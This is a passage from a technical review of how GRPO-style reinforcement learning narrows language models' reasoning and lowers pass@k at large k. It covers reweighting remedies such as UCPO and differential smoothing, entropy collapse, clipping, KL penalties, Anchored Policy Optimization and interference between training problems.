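|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 2.4 | 6% |
| 0.09 | 0.72 | 47% |
| 0.01 | 0.08 | 92% |

GRPO then updates the policy, which Lochab and colleagues model as a softmax over solutions. Each solution has a score z, called a logit, and a probability proportional to exp(z). Each rollout of a correct solution raises that solution's logit by η × A⁺, where η is the learning rate and A⁺ is the advantage of correct rollouts in the group. A softmax gradient normally also includes a term that shifts the other logits, but this term cancels because GRPO's advantages sum to zero within a group. The update therefore changes only the logits of solutions that appear in the group, and common solutions appear more often.

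The ratio between two correct solutions therefore drifts apart. The expected change in its logarithm in one step is

η × A⁺ × G × (π₁ − π₂),

which is positive whenever the first solution is more common. If each correct rollout adds 0.1 to a logit, the ratio between the solutions at 0.30 and 0.01 grows from 30 to about 38 in a single average step. The gap in probability is then wider, so the next step tends to increase the ratio by more.

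In the last stage, a solution is lost because its probability has fallen well below 1/G, so most groups contain no example of it and training barely reinforces it. Lochab and colleagues call this loss irreversible, which is true more in practice than in principle. With groups of 8, a solution with probability 0.01 still appears in about one group in 13, and its probability could recover. At 0.001 it appears in about one group in 125, and few training runs return to a problem that often.

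Whether a missed solution loses probability depends on the wrong answers in the group, though Lochab and colleagues argue that it always does, because the other solutions' gains must come from somewhere. If the group contains many copies of one dominant wrong answer, the update lowers that answer's probability, and part of what it loses goes to solutions that weren't sampled. A missed solution can then gain probability while still falling behind the correct solutions that were sampled.

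They tested the cycle on a toy policy with 20 possible outputs, three of them correct. When the correct outputs started with probabilities in the ratio 4:2:1, the most probable one became dominant in all five runs of 300 steps. The same happened with a ratio of 1.5:1.2:1. When the three started with equal probabilities, one still became dominant in every run, but it was one output in three of the runs and each of the other two in one run. The total probability of a correct output stayed high throughout, so the reward alone would not have revealed the collapse.

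The toy policy is trained on the same problem 300 times, which is unusual for language models. In Lochab and colleagues' language-model experiments, training passed over the problem set twice, so each problem contributed only 16 rollouts. Two passes are hardly enough for the cycle to complete on any one problem. If the cycle explains narrowing in real models, it must work through approaches that many problems share, which the toy policy doesn't model because it is a softmax over a fixed list of solutions.

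### Systematic pull or random drift

Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar (2026), in *The Reasoning-Creativity Trade-off*, conclude instead that GRPO has no average tendency to favour common correct solutions over rare ones. In their analysis, the ratio between the probabilities of any two correct solutions changes only through random variation in which responses each batch contains. Nothing corrects these changes, so they accumulate until one solution or a small set takes over by chance. Biologists call the same process genetic drift, in which a gene variant with no advantage can spread through a small population.

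Random drift should be slower in larger batches, and it was in their simulations, which used 12 possible responses, eight of them correct and grouped into three strategies. One response took over after a median of about 4,700 steps with a batch size of 16, but none had done so after 5,000 steps with a batch size of 64. By contrast, their equations predict a systematic "winner-takes-all" collapse for STaR, an older method that fine-tunes a model on its own correct responses.

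The two analyses disagree because they assume different effects for one training step. Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar use the replicator equation, a standard model of selection in evolutionary theory, in which

rate of change of log π(y) = score of y − average score.

GRPO gives all correct solutions the same score, so a single step multiplies their probabilities by the same factor, however rare they are. Lochab and colleagues instead apply ordinary gradient ascent to the logits, which raises each correct solution's logit in proportion to its current probability. GRPO gives equal weight to each rollout of a solution with probability 0.01 and each rollout of one with probability 0.30. To produce the replicator equation from samples, an update would have to give each rollout of the rarer solution thirty times as much weight, because that solution is sampled one-thirtieth as often.

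The table shows how both rules progress until the total probability of a correct response reaches 0.95. Sixty wrong answers start with a probability of 0.01 each, for a total of 0.60. Both calculations use exact averages, so the results involve no randomness.

| Solution | Start | Replicator equation | Gradient ascent on logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Less common | 0.09 | 0.21 | 0.011 |
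| Rare | 0.01 | 0.024 | 0.0009 |

Both rules give the same pass@k on this problem, but gradient ascent has nearly eliminated two of the three solutions. The collapse is milder when the model starts with a single wrong answer at 0.60, but the less common solution still falls to 0.07.

Lochab and colleagues' toy runs fit the systematic account better. Under random drift, a solution's chance of taking over equals its initial share of the correct probability. In the runs that started at 1.5:1.2:1, the leading solution had a 41% share, so under drift it would win all five runs only about 1% of the time. But the toy policy is trained by gradient ascent on its logits, so these runs confirm the algebra without showing that language models behave the same way. In Ruiz Luyten and van der Schaar's simulations, one version of GRPO also updates logits directly from sampled groups, so some of the takeover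 they attribute to chance may reflect a systematic pull.

Language models don't exactly match either assumption. They have no separate logit for each solution, and a training step that favours one response also changes the probability of every similar response. The optimiser also rescales the gradients. Measurements on trained models are therefore more informative than either equation.

He, Fried and Welleck (2025) made such a measurement in *Rewarding the Unlikely*. They used GRPO, with 32 rollouts per theorem, to train DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5-SFT, a model that writes proofs in the formal language Lean. Lean checks every step of a proof, so a lucky guess can't count as correct. For the first 800 training problems, they ranked each problem's rollouts by their probability under the initial model. They then recorded how often the final model gave a correct proof a higher probability than the initial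 model had.

Correct proofs near the top of the ranking usually gained probability, while those near the bottom almost never did. He et al. call this "rank bias" and found it again in a small neural network that chose among 128 actions. There, GRPO improved success on the training task but lowered pass@32 on harder versions. If GRPO multiplied the probability of every correct response by the same factor, rank would make no difference, so these results suggest that GRPO systematically favours correct responses that are already probable. They don't show how strong this effect is for reasoning strategies, because the ranking compares individual proofs, and a proof can be improbable just because of its length or wording.

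The neglected responses matter most at large k. He and colleagues point out that raising a solution's probability by a fifth has the greatest effect on pass@k when that probability is near 1/k. A problem with p = 1/512 has a 63% chance of at least one success in 512 attempts, and raising p by a fifth increases that to 70%. The same increase at p = 1/2 barely changes pass@512. In their main experiment, GRPO clearly improved results for up to 16 attempts, but the trained model did worse than the initial model at the largest numbers of attempts they tried, up to 512.

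### Giving rare correct responses more weight

Several remedies keep GRPO's sampling and change the weight of each sampled response according to its probability.

He and colleagues' "unlikeliness reward" reduces the reward of correct responses that are common within their group. It ranks all G rollouts from most probable (rank 0) to least probable, and sets the reward to

R × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank)/G).

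A correct rollout gets a reward of 0.75 if it is the most probable in its group and almost 1 if it is the least probable. Wrong rollouts still get 0. The update skips groups whose rollouts all had the same reward before this adjustment, so that no group trains the model on rarity alone.

Gai and colleagues' method, "differential smoothing", adjusts the advantages instead. It treats correct and wrong rollouts differently:

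- correct: A − γ₁ × log π(y)
- wrong: A + γ₂ × log π(y)

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so a rare correct response gets a larger bonus than a common one, and a rare wrong response gets a larger penalty than a common one. The correct-response term spreads probability over more solutions. The wrong-response term is meant to improve accuracy without affecting that spread. On Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines three or four given numbers to reach a target, Gai and colleagues set γ₁ to 0.03 and γ₂ to 0.01.

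Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization (UCPO), from Lochab and colleagues, starts from a stated goal: all probability on correct solutions, shared equally among them. They show that this distribution is the safest one if a later change makes some solutions unusable and nobody knows in advance which. Their objective is

log p − τ × KL(u ‖ q),

where q is the model's distribution over correct solutions, u is the uniform distribution over the same solutions, and τ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, UCPO takes the total advantage that GRPO would give to the n correct rollouts in a group and divides it up again. A share of 1 − τ goes to them equally, and the remaining τ goes to each in proportion to 1/π(y). They used τ = 0.2.

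The direction of the KL divergence matters. Reversing it to KL(q ‖ u) would amount to maximising the entropy of q. The reversed objective has the same optimum, but its gradient weights each solution by its current probability, so it would barely raise the probability of a solution that had almost vanished.

The following table applies each rule to one group of eight rollouts. The three correct rollouts have probabilities of 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, and ranks of 0, 3 and 7 for the unlikeliness reward.

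| Rule | Advantage at 0.30 | Advantage at 0.09 | Advantage at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1.29 | 1.29 | 1.29 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1.03 | 1.25 | 1.55 |
| Differential smoothing | 1.33 | 1.36 | 1.43 |
| UCPO | 1.06 | 1.11 | 1.71 |

The smoothing bonus looks small here because the example uses probabilities of whole strategies. A single response of several hundred tokens has a far lower probability, so its bonus can exceed the original advantage. As written, the formula also tends to give longer responses a larger bonus, because every extra token lowers the response's probability. UCPO and the unlikeliness reward are less affected because they only compare responses within a group, but they still usually treat long solutions as rare.

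*The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) argues for another kind of reweighting, negative reinforcement, which gives wrong responses more weight in the update relative to correct ones. The average gradient doesn't explain why this should preserve rare solutions. In a plain policy gradient method, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average update, so rewards of 0 for correct and −1 for wrong responses have the same average effect as rewards of 1 and 0. Penalties alone therefore widen the gap between common and rare solutions just as fast, on average, as rewards alone.

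Individual groups do differ, however. In the softmax model, updates from correct responses alone raise the logits of the solutions that happened to appear and lower the logits of those that didn't. The logit of the solution at 0.01 would fall slightly in 92% of groups and jump in the rest. Updates from wrong responses alone slightly raise the logit of every correct solution, including those the group missed. A rare solution is then less likely to disappear because several groups in a row missed it. This effect would matter most with small groups and few visits to each problem.

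### How well the reweighting works

He et al. trained the model on 9,600 theorems in a single pass. As each theorem came up in training, they counted it as proved if the model succeeded within 32 attempts. All the modified runs in the table below used a KL weight of 0.10, while standard GRPO used 0.02.

| Method | Gradient passes per batch | Theorems proved |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model, no training | – | 7,707 |
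| Standard GRPO | 1 | 7,860 |
| GRPO | 2 | 8,008 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 1 | 8,023 |
| Unlikeliness reward | 2 | 8,065 |

Taking a second gradient pass over each batch did almost as well as the unlikeliness reward. According to He et al., this works because the first pass pushes common responses past the clipping limit, so the second pass works on rare ones. The extra pass added about 70 seconds to a step that otherwise took roughly 190, and training became unstable at four passes. With two passes and the same KL weight, the unlikeliness reward accounts for 57 additional theorems, or 0.6% of the total.

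On 200 held-out theorems, the reward substantially improved success at large numbers of attempts but slightly reduced it at one or two. A control run that only raised the weight of the KL penalty stopped the decline at large k but barely improved on the initial model. The stronger KL penalty therefore seems to have preserved existing solutions, while the other changes produced most of the gain.

A larger run on 11,000 theorems raised pass@128 on the held-out theorems from 83.1% to 88.8%. DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained version of the model scored 87.5%, within the margin of error of that result. On miniF2F, a standard benchmark of formal competition problems, the initial model scored 49.2%, He and colleagues' model 50.6% and DeepSeek's 51.2%. He and colleagues' method therefore showed no clear advantage over ordinary GRPO on miniF2F, although DeepSeek used different training data, so the algorithms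 can't be compared cleanly.

Gai and colleagues tested differential smoothing on Countdown and five mathematics benchmarks, using models with up to 8 billion parameters. On Countdown, it improved pass@k over GRPO by about 4% at every k. On the mathematics benchmarks, it raised pass@1 by 0.2 to 2.9 points and pass@64 by 0.5 to 6.7 points. Using both adjustments worked better than either alone. In their tests on Countdown and MATH500, the unlikeliness reward did worse than differential smoothing at every k.

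They also compared GRPO and differential smoothing with the base model at much larger k, which most studies of remedies don't do. The table shows the differences from the base model in percentage points.

| Attempts per problem | GRPO minus base | Differential smoothing minus base |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +9.5 | +12.7 |
| 64 | +8.8 | +8.3 |
| 128 | +10.3 | +9.8 |
| 1,024 | +5.1 | +6.8 |
| 2,048 | +0.7 | +4.0 |
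| 4,096 | −2.6 | +1.9 |
| 8,192 | −3.8 | +1.6 |

GRPO falls below the base model somewhere between 2,048 and 3,072 attempts, while the smoothed model stays above the base model throughout. This is the most direct evidence that reweighting can keep a trained model's curve from crossing the base model's within a tested range. But GRPO is slightly ahead of the smoothed model at 64 and 128 attempts. The smoothed model's lead over the base model also shrinks to 1.6 points at the largest number of attempts, a gap that a few problems could account for on a typical mathematics benchmark.

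For UCPO, Lochab and colleagues trained three models on 10,000 competition problems, with eight rollouts per problem. The table gives averages over five mathematics benchmarks, in per cent.

| Model | GRPO, pass@1 | UCPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@64 | UCPO, pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 41.8 | 39.7 | 74.8 | 78.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 47.4 | 47.6 | 79.7 | 83.3 |
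| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.1 | 33.9 | 68.4 | 73.2 |

UCPO gained 3.5 to 4.8 points with 64 attempts. With one attempt, it lost two points on the smallest model and changed little on the others. The largest improvement over GRPO on any one benchmark, 13.3 points for Qwen2.5-7B on AIME 2024, amounts to four problems out of 30. The evaluation drew only 64 responses per problem, so each pass@64 figure comes from a single trial.

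To check whether the correct responses had become more varied, Lochab and colleagues also measured the share of mathematical expressions in a correct response that appear in none of the other correct responses to the same problem. Averaged over the benchmarks, this share was 0.182 with GRPO and 0.215 with UCPO. Adding an entropy bonus to the objective lowered it to 0.154, even though the bonus is meant to increase variety. This supports their argument for targeting the correct responses specifically, although different expressions don't always mean different strategies.

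But variety among correct responses explains only part of the gain at 64 attempts. On each model, the best of five other methods came within 0.8 points of UCPO, and on the distilled 7B model the gap was 0.2. None of those methods sets a target for how the model should share probability among correct solutions. The main results compare the training methods with each other, not with the base models. They therefore show that UCPO flattens the curve less than GRPO does, but not that the trained model can still solve everything the base model could.

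All three probability-based rules reward improbable responses regardless of why they are improbable. Such a response may contain a different idea, or it may reach the usual one by a roundabout route. If the checker tests only final answers, the response may also be a lucky guess, which the rules would then give extra weight. That last risk applies to the mathematics experiments but not to the Lean experiments by He and colleagues. Content-based bonuses address the problem by comparing what responses say.

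The possible gain also depends on the task. Gai and colleagues counted an average of 15.7 different correct solutions per problem on Countdown, 3.7 in mathematics and 1.5 on a set of logic puzzles. When a problem has only one correct solution, training can't shift probability from one correct solution to another. It can lower p only by neglecting the problem or by damaging the model's ability to solve it while the model learns others.

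No reweighting rule can reward a solution that never appears among the rollouts. For the three solutions with probabilities 0.30, 0.09 and 0.01, UCPO's formula with τ = 0.2 would ideally give the rarest 8.7% of the upward push, compared with the 2.5% implied by its share of correct responses. But with eight rollouts, the rarest solution is absent from 92% of groups and gets no upward push in them. A solution the model finds once in 10,000 attempts is absent from 99.9% of groups.

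## Falling entropy, and attempts to keep the model's choices open

A model that abandons its rarer solutions also becomes more certain about individual tokens. Researchers track this through token entropy, which measures how uncertain the model is about its next token. At a single position, where token a has probability π(a), the entropy is

H = −Σ π(a) log π(a).

The entropy of a model's next-token distribution is 0.69 when two tokens have probability 0.5 each, 0.06 when they have 0.99 and 0.01, and zero when the model is certain. A model's token entropy is the average of this value over all positions in many responses. Monitoring it during training takes almost no extra computation, whereas measuring pass@k at large k requires hundreds of extra samples per problem. Many remedies are designed to keep token entropy from falling.

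Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, trained 11 base models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. Entropy fell steeply at the start of every run. On average, the first 200 of 2,400 gradient steps accounted for 73% of the fall in entropy and 76% of the gain in accuracy. *DAPO* reports the same early collapse, and says the rollouts in some groups were nearly identical.

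### Why reinforcing likely tokens lowers entropy

Entropy changes when training changes the logits. Cui and colleagues show that the change at one position is approximately

ΔH ≈ −Cov( log π(a), Δz(a) ),

where Δz(a) is the change in token a's logit, and the covariance weights each token by its probability. Under ordinary policy gradient, Δz(a) = η × π(a) × A(a), where η is the learning rate and A(a) is the token's advantage. Entropy therefore falls when the tokens that gain are mostly the ones that were already likely.

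The derivation of the formula in *CE-GPPO* (2025) shows that raising a single token's logit changes the entropy at a rate of −π(a) × (log π(a) + H), which is negative only if π(a) is above a threshold of exp(−H). At a position with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is 0.80 and the threshold is 0.45, so raising the first token's logit lowers the entropy and raising either of the others increases it. Lowering a token's logit has the opposite effect, so penalizing rare tokens also lowers entropy.

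Suppose that exactly one of these three tokens leads to a correct answer and earns a reward of 1, and that the advantage is the reward minus its average. The table shows how one update with η = 1 changes the entropy.

| Probability of the correct token | Change by the formula | Exact change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | −0.099 | −0.102 |
| 0.2 | +0.066 | +0.062 |
| 0.1 | +0.032 | +0.032 |

If the model's confidence is accurate, the first case happens 70% of the time, the second 20% and the third 10%, and entropy falls by about 0.05 on average. Cui and colleagues similarly explain the early drop by noting that base models are usually right about the responses they favour. They measured the covariance while training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO, treating each whole response as a single choice. The covariance stayed positive throughout, closely followed the fall in entropy, and was higher on easier problems.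 Some loss of entropy is thus a normal result of learning, and it doesn't harm pass@k on a problem where the favoured answer is correct.

Cui and colleagues also found that accuracy R on test problems followed the curve

R = −a × exp(H) + b,

where a and b depend on the model and the training data. With invented values of a = 20 and b = 60, accuracy would be 23.6% at an entropy of 0.6, 37.9% at 0.1 and 40% at zero. Entropy can't go below zero, so b − a is the highest accuracy that the curve allows. For the Qwen2.5 models, a curve fitted to the first 36 training steps predicted accuracy over the next 200 with an average error of about one percentage point.

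This fit doesn't show that losing entropy causes the gain. Accuracy rises and entropy falls smoothly over the same steps, so a curve with two free coefficients could fit them whatever the cause. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that runs with other models, or with training responses from other sources, show different patterns. The ceiling applies only to accuracy, so pass@k could rise, stay level or fall as the model approaches it.

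### Clipping and the tokens it restrains

Clipping adds to the effect by limiting how far the probabilities of rare tokens can rise. With the usual symmetric bound of 0.2, a token with probability 0.01 in a correct rollout gets no further push once it reaches 0.012. A token at 0.9 never reaches the limit, because its probability would have to rise to 1.08.

DAPO raises the upper bound to 0.28, a rule known as "clip-higher", which lets the rare token reach a probability of 0.0128 in one batch. The difference is small, but it compounds. If every batch pushed the token to the limit, its probability would pass 0.5 after 22 batches under the old bound and 16 under the new one.

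In wrong rollouts, the lower bound protects rare tokens, because a token with probability 0.01 is no longer pushed down once it reaches 0.008. *Clip-Low Increases Entropy and Clip-High Decreases Entropy in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) found that removing only the upper bound increased entropy, and removing only the lower bound reduced it. But clipping can't be the root cause of the decline, since entropy also fell in Cui and colleagues' covariance experiment, which used no clipping.

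Clip-higher keeps entropy up. *Towards Full Pipeline FP8 Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2026) reports that entropy gradually rose over a 200-step DAPO run on Qwen3-14B-Base, and *Scaling Up RL* (2025) says the rule helped retain entropy in prolonged training. However, the rule does not always preserve pass@k. DAPO includes it but still lost coverage on most benchmarks in Wu and colleagues' comparison with supervised fine-tuning.

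Cui and colleagues' remedies, Clip-Cov and KL-Cov, act on the few tokens with the largest covariance. A token's covariance here is the difference between its log-probability and the batch average, multiplied by the difference between its advantage and the batch average. In the first training step of Qwen2.5-7B, it averaged 0.003 over all tokens but 5.65 over the top 0.02%. Clip-Cov randomly picks tokens with a covariance between 1 and 5, up to 0.02% of the batch, and leaves them out of the update. KL-Cov keeps the tokens with the largest covariance in the update but penalises changes in their probability.

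Products as large as 5.65 must come mostly from rare tokens in wrong rollouts. With eight rollouts per problem, an advantage can't exceed 2.65, and a token's log-probability can't exceed the batch average by much more than the token entropy, which is usually below 1 in these models. A common token in a correct rollout therefore can't produce such a large product. Both remedies seem to work largely by limiting how far training lowers the probability of rare tokens, as the lower clipping bound does.

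KL-Cov kept entropy more than ten times as high as plain GRPO. It raised average accuracy on seven mathematics benchmarks from 38.6% to 40.6% for a 7B model and from 45.8% to 52.2% for a 32B model. Clip-higher reached 38.8% for the 7B model and 47.2% for the 32B model, and its runs became unstable later in training. Cui and colleagues report no pass@k results for any of these methods.

Later runs with Clip-Cov had mixed results. *What Broke & Why* describes a run in which entropy declined slowly from 0.73 to 0.64 while accuracy improved on simple questions. But in *Not All Entropy Is Equal* (2026), the MATH500 score of a 7B model trained with Clip-Cov fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its responses had grown to the token limit, and almost none contained a final answer in the required format. Once nearly every rollout failed, most updates had no group with both correct and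 incorrect rollouts to learn from, and no tokens for Clip-Cov to act on.

### Entropy bonuses and selective updates

The traditional way to maintain entropy in reinforcement learning is to add an entropy bonus, α × H, to the objective. Cui and colleagues tried four values of α. The two smallest, 0.0001 and 0.001, had little effect on entropy, and the largest, 0.01, made it explode. A value of 0.005 held entropy steady, but accuracy was no better than in the other runs.

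An entropy bonus increases uncertainty everywhere, including at positions where only one token makes sense. If it moved 1% of the probability to wrong tokens at each of 1,000 such positions, the model would have about a 0.004% chance of choosing no wrong tokens, although it can recover from some slips. This may be why an entropy bonus made correct responses less varied in the UCPO experiments. On problems where every rollout fails, the bonus is the only part of the objective that still has an effect, and it favours randomness over any particular solution.

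*Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) uses as a baseline an adaptive version of the bonus, which adjusts α to keep entropy above a floor. The floor can be the model's entropy before training, which was 0.37 in that study. Adjusting α this way makes the strength of the bonus easier to set, but the bonus still spreads the extra uncertainty over all positions.

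Other methods use entropy to decide which tokens matter most. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) adds an entropy-based term to the advantage and reports better performance on complex reasoning tasks. *Beyond the 80/20 Rule* concentrates updates on the minority of tokens with the highest entropy, which often mark a choice between lines of reasoning. The other tokens contribute little because the policy gradient is weak where the model is nearly certain. For example, when two options have probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01, the average gradient is about one twenty-fifth as strong as at an even split.

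Neither method directly rewards keeping several lines of reasoning available. If the more likely branch also has the higher advantage, an update at that position still makes the other branch less likely. Better accuracy from these methods is therefore weak evidence that they preserve pass@k.

### KL penalties and mass-covering divergences

A KL penalty limits the fall in entropy indirectly, by keeping the model close to the reference model. At the KL-regularised optimum, pass@k would never drop below the reference model's, but results from training are mixed. When Yue and colleagues added a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 to GRPO, pass@1 stayed about the same and pass@128 became much lower. Cui and colleagues found that a KL penalty stabilised entropy but reduced accuracy. But in He and colleagues' Lean experiments, a stronger penalty stopped the decline in pass@k at large k.

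The direction of the divergence may explain part of this weakness. The usual penalty is KL(π ‖ π_ref), an average over the trained model's own responses. A solution the model no longer produces hardly affects that average. Suppose the reference model uses two approaches with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1. The table shows both directions of the divergence as the second approach disappears from the trained model.

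| Trained model's probability for the second approach | KL(π ‖ π_ref) | KL(π_ref ‖ π) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.37 |
| 0.00001 | 0.11 | 0.83 |

The usual penalty levels off at 0.105. With a coefficient of 0.001, abandoning the second approach adds a penalty of about 0.0001, which is negligible next to a reward of 1. The reversed divergence keeps growing as the approach disappears. Divergences that behave this way are called mass-covering, because they force the model to keep some probability wherever the target distribution has it. UCPO, which improved pass@64, uses such a penalty, with the uniform distribution over correct solutions as its target.

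GRPO's own KL term uses an estimate that averages to the usual KL divergence, but differentiating that estimate on a fixed set of samples gives, on average, the gradient of the mass-covering KL divergence. This protects a disappearing token only when the token is sampled. If a token's probability has dropped from 0.1 to 0.001, it is sampled about once in 1,000 draws, and the KL term then pushes its probability back up with a weight of 99. For any given context, most batches contain no such correction.

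### Anchored Policy Optimization

*Anchored Policy Optimization* (Wang, Li and colleagues, February 2026) argues that a KL penalty also resists growing confidence in correct steps. Its method, APO, changes only the update from wrong rollouts. When training lowers a wrong token's probability, the softmax raises the other tokens' logits in proportion to their current probabilities, so most of the freed probability goes to tokens that were already likely and rare alternatives recover very little.

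For each token in a wrong rollout, APO takes the reference model's eight most likely tokens at that position and removes the sampled token if it is among them. It then computes an anchor ratio, which is the total probability of the remaining tokens under the trained model divided by their total under the reference model. In the GRPO objective, APO replaces the usual probability ratio r with

1.05 × r − 0.1 × (anchor ratio).

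The advantage is negative, so the update lowers this quantity. It makes the sampled token less likely and shifts probability towards other tokens that are likely under the reference model.

The choice of eight tokens draws on a test with written solutions to 1,000 MATH problems. The most likely token under Qwen2.5-Math-7B matched the next token of the solution 83.8% of the time, and the top eight included it 97.5% of the time. At that rate, a 200-token solution would contain about five tokens outside the top eight. APO allows such tokens but doesn't help to recover them.

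The pull is also weaker than a true mass-covering penalty. It acts on the combined probability of the listed tokens, so a model that puts all its probability on one of them satisfies it as well as a model that spreads probability across them all. Each listed token gains in proportion to its current probability, so one that has nearly disappeared gains little.

Wang and colleagues tested APO on three models and five mathematics benchmarks. Each table cell gives average pass@1, then average pass@K, both in per cent. K is 256 on AIME and AMC, and 16 on MATH500 and Minerva.

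| Method | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 22.4 / 71.9 | 27.7 / 77.0 | 18.8 / 55.1 |
| GRPO | 42.7 / 70.6 | 48.7 / 76.6 | 25.1 / 43.8 |
| GRPO with KL penalty | 37.8 / 72.9 | 44.5 / 75.1 | 22.0 / 47.0 |
| APO | 43.6 / 73.4 | 50.7 / 78.1 | 25.5 / 47.1 |

APO has the best average on both measures among the trained models. On the two Qwen models, its pass@K is also slightly higher than the base model's. The margins are small, however. Three AIME 2024 problems account for 2.0 points of its 2.8-point lead over GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B. On the Llama model, GRPO lowered pass@K by 11.3 points, and APO recovered only 3.3 of them, about as many as the KL penalty did.

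The KL penalty lowered pass@1 by three to five points on every model. It raised pass@K on two models but lowered it on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. On that model, Wang and colleagues also applied the penalty only to wrong rollouts, which recovered 2.3 points of pass@1 but left pass@K unchanged. APO's advantage over a KL penalty therefore comes from more than its timing. Without APO's pull, pass@1 on the same model fell from 50.7% to 48.9%. A weaker pull gave slightly higher coverage but lower accuracy, so APO still involves some trade-off between the two.

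### Testing entropy as the cause

Yue and colleagues concluded that reduced entropy contributes to the loss at large k but doesn't fully account for it. They raised the trained model's sampling temperature until its output entropy matched that of the base model at temperature 0.6. Pass@k improved slightly over the trained model's own results at 0.6 but stayed below the base model's.

The test is limited because temperature is a crude way to restore choices. Raising it increases uncertainty at every position without changing how the tokens rank by probability. Two models can then have the same average entropy even though one is uncertain about its approach and the other about its wording. Changing the temperature after training also doesn't show what the model would have learned if entropy had stayed high throughout.

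Models that kept their entropy during training are a better test of that possibility. Wu and colleagues compared token entropy with answer entropy, which measures how spread out a model's final answers are. They sampled 32 responses to each problem and computed answer entropy as −Σ f log f, where f is the share of responses that give a particular answer.

| Model | Token entropy, before → after | Answer entropy, before → after | Accuracy, before → after |
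|---|---|---|---|
| ProRL | 0.44 → 0.52 | 1.30 → 0.66 | 54.5% → 65.4% |
| DAPO-32B | 0.18 → 0.29 | 1.61 → 0.61 | 43.0% → 61.3% |

Both models became more uncertain about individual tokens while their answers became more concentrated. An answer entropy of 1.61 corresponds to five equally common answers, and 0.61 to fewer than two. A model can vary its wording or the order of its steps and still arrive at the same answer. Both kinds of entropy fell in the AceReason and Skywork models, but the 7B version of Skywork had lower token entropy than the 7B version of AceReason (0.16 against 0.23) and higher answer entropy (0.54 against 0.50).

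Keeping token entropy high does not seem to be enough to prevent the flattening. DAPO-32B ended with higher token entropy than its base model, but the base model overtook it at large k in Yue and colleagues' tests. The ProRL model also stopped solving far more problems than it began solving. Both training recipes included other changes, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of entropy.

Answer entropy is no substitute for pass@k either. A model that gives the correct answer 90% of the time and one wrong answer 10% of the time has an answer entropy of 0.33, and so does a model with those shares reversed. Yet pass@16 is almost 100% for the first model and 81% for the second. Answer entropy has to fall as a model approaches perfect accuracy on problems with a single correct answer, so a fall is harmful only where the answers concentrate on a wrong one.

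Similarly, when *Not All Entropy Is Equal* compared training methods, their rankings by accuracy and by pass@64 didn't match their ranking by entropy. GTPO drove entropy close to zero early in training, but its 7B model still scored 71.0% on MATH500. DAPO had the best single-attempt accuracy on that benchmark, 77.2%, but KL-Cov had the higher pass@64, 94.0% against DAPO's 92.6%. Cui and colleagues also found no relationship between the entropy level they imposed and the model's performance.

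Very low entropy can still stop progress, because nearly identical rollouts give GRPO little to compare and no new approach to reinforce. Above that point, average entropy is a poor guide to pass@k because it covers all tokens on all problems, while pass@k at large k depends on the success rate p on the hardest problems. On problems the model rarely solves, p can fall during training even if average entropy stays steady.

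## Why training effort goes to problems the model already solves

Losing alternative solutions to a problem doesn't lower pass@k on that problem unless p falls too. It can lower pass@k on other problems, because all problems share the same model parameters. Benchmark problems are normally kept out of the training set, so their p changes only through updates made on training problems. An update that makes an approach rarer on problems the model can solve another way also makes it rarer on problems that only that approach solves.

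In an invented example, a model either reasons in words or writes code. It can't tell which problems need which approach, so it writes code 30% of the time on every problem. On 90 of 100 problems, reasoning in words succeeds 80% of the time and writing code succeeds 40% of the time. On the other 10, reasoning in words never succeeds and writing code succeeds half the time. After training, the model almost never writes code.

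| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Responses that use code | 30% | 0.1% |
| p on the 90 problems | 0.68 | 0.80 |
| p on the 10 problems | 0.15 | 0.0005 |
| Pass@1 | 62.7% | 72.0% |
| Pass@64 | 100% | 90.3% |

This change raises the average reward, because each percentage point that moves from code to words raises p by 0.004 on 90 problems and lowers it by 0.005 on 10. Coverage falls here because the model treats both types of problem alike. If it could tell them apart, it would use words on the 90 and code on the 10, and its pass@1 would be 77%.

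Coverage can also fall when there are no alternative solutions to lose. Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (*F-GRPO*, 2026) trained a model to navigate mazes and accepted only one action sequence per maze, the shortest path. Pass@k at large k still declined under GRPO. Since each maze had only one correct sequence, the model must have become less likely to find it on some mazes.

### Interference between problems

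Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, describe how an update carries over. Suppose a training step uses response y to problem x, with advantage A. For a small learning rate η, the effect on response y′ to another problem x′ is approximately

change in log π(y′|x′) = η × K × A,

where K is the dot product of two gradients. One is the direction in parameter space that makes y more likely, and the other is the direction that makes y′ more likely. If K is positive, reinforcing y also makes y′ more likely. If K is negative, reinforcing y makes y′ less likely. When y′ is a correct response that loses probability in this way, Nguyen and colleagues call the effect negative interference.

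*Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a toy model to show how K can become negative. The model chooses between two answers, 0 and 1, and at first strongly favors 0. The correct answer is 0 on easy problems and 1 on hard ones. When an easy and a hard problem look similar to the model, any update that raises p on one lowers it on the other.

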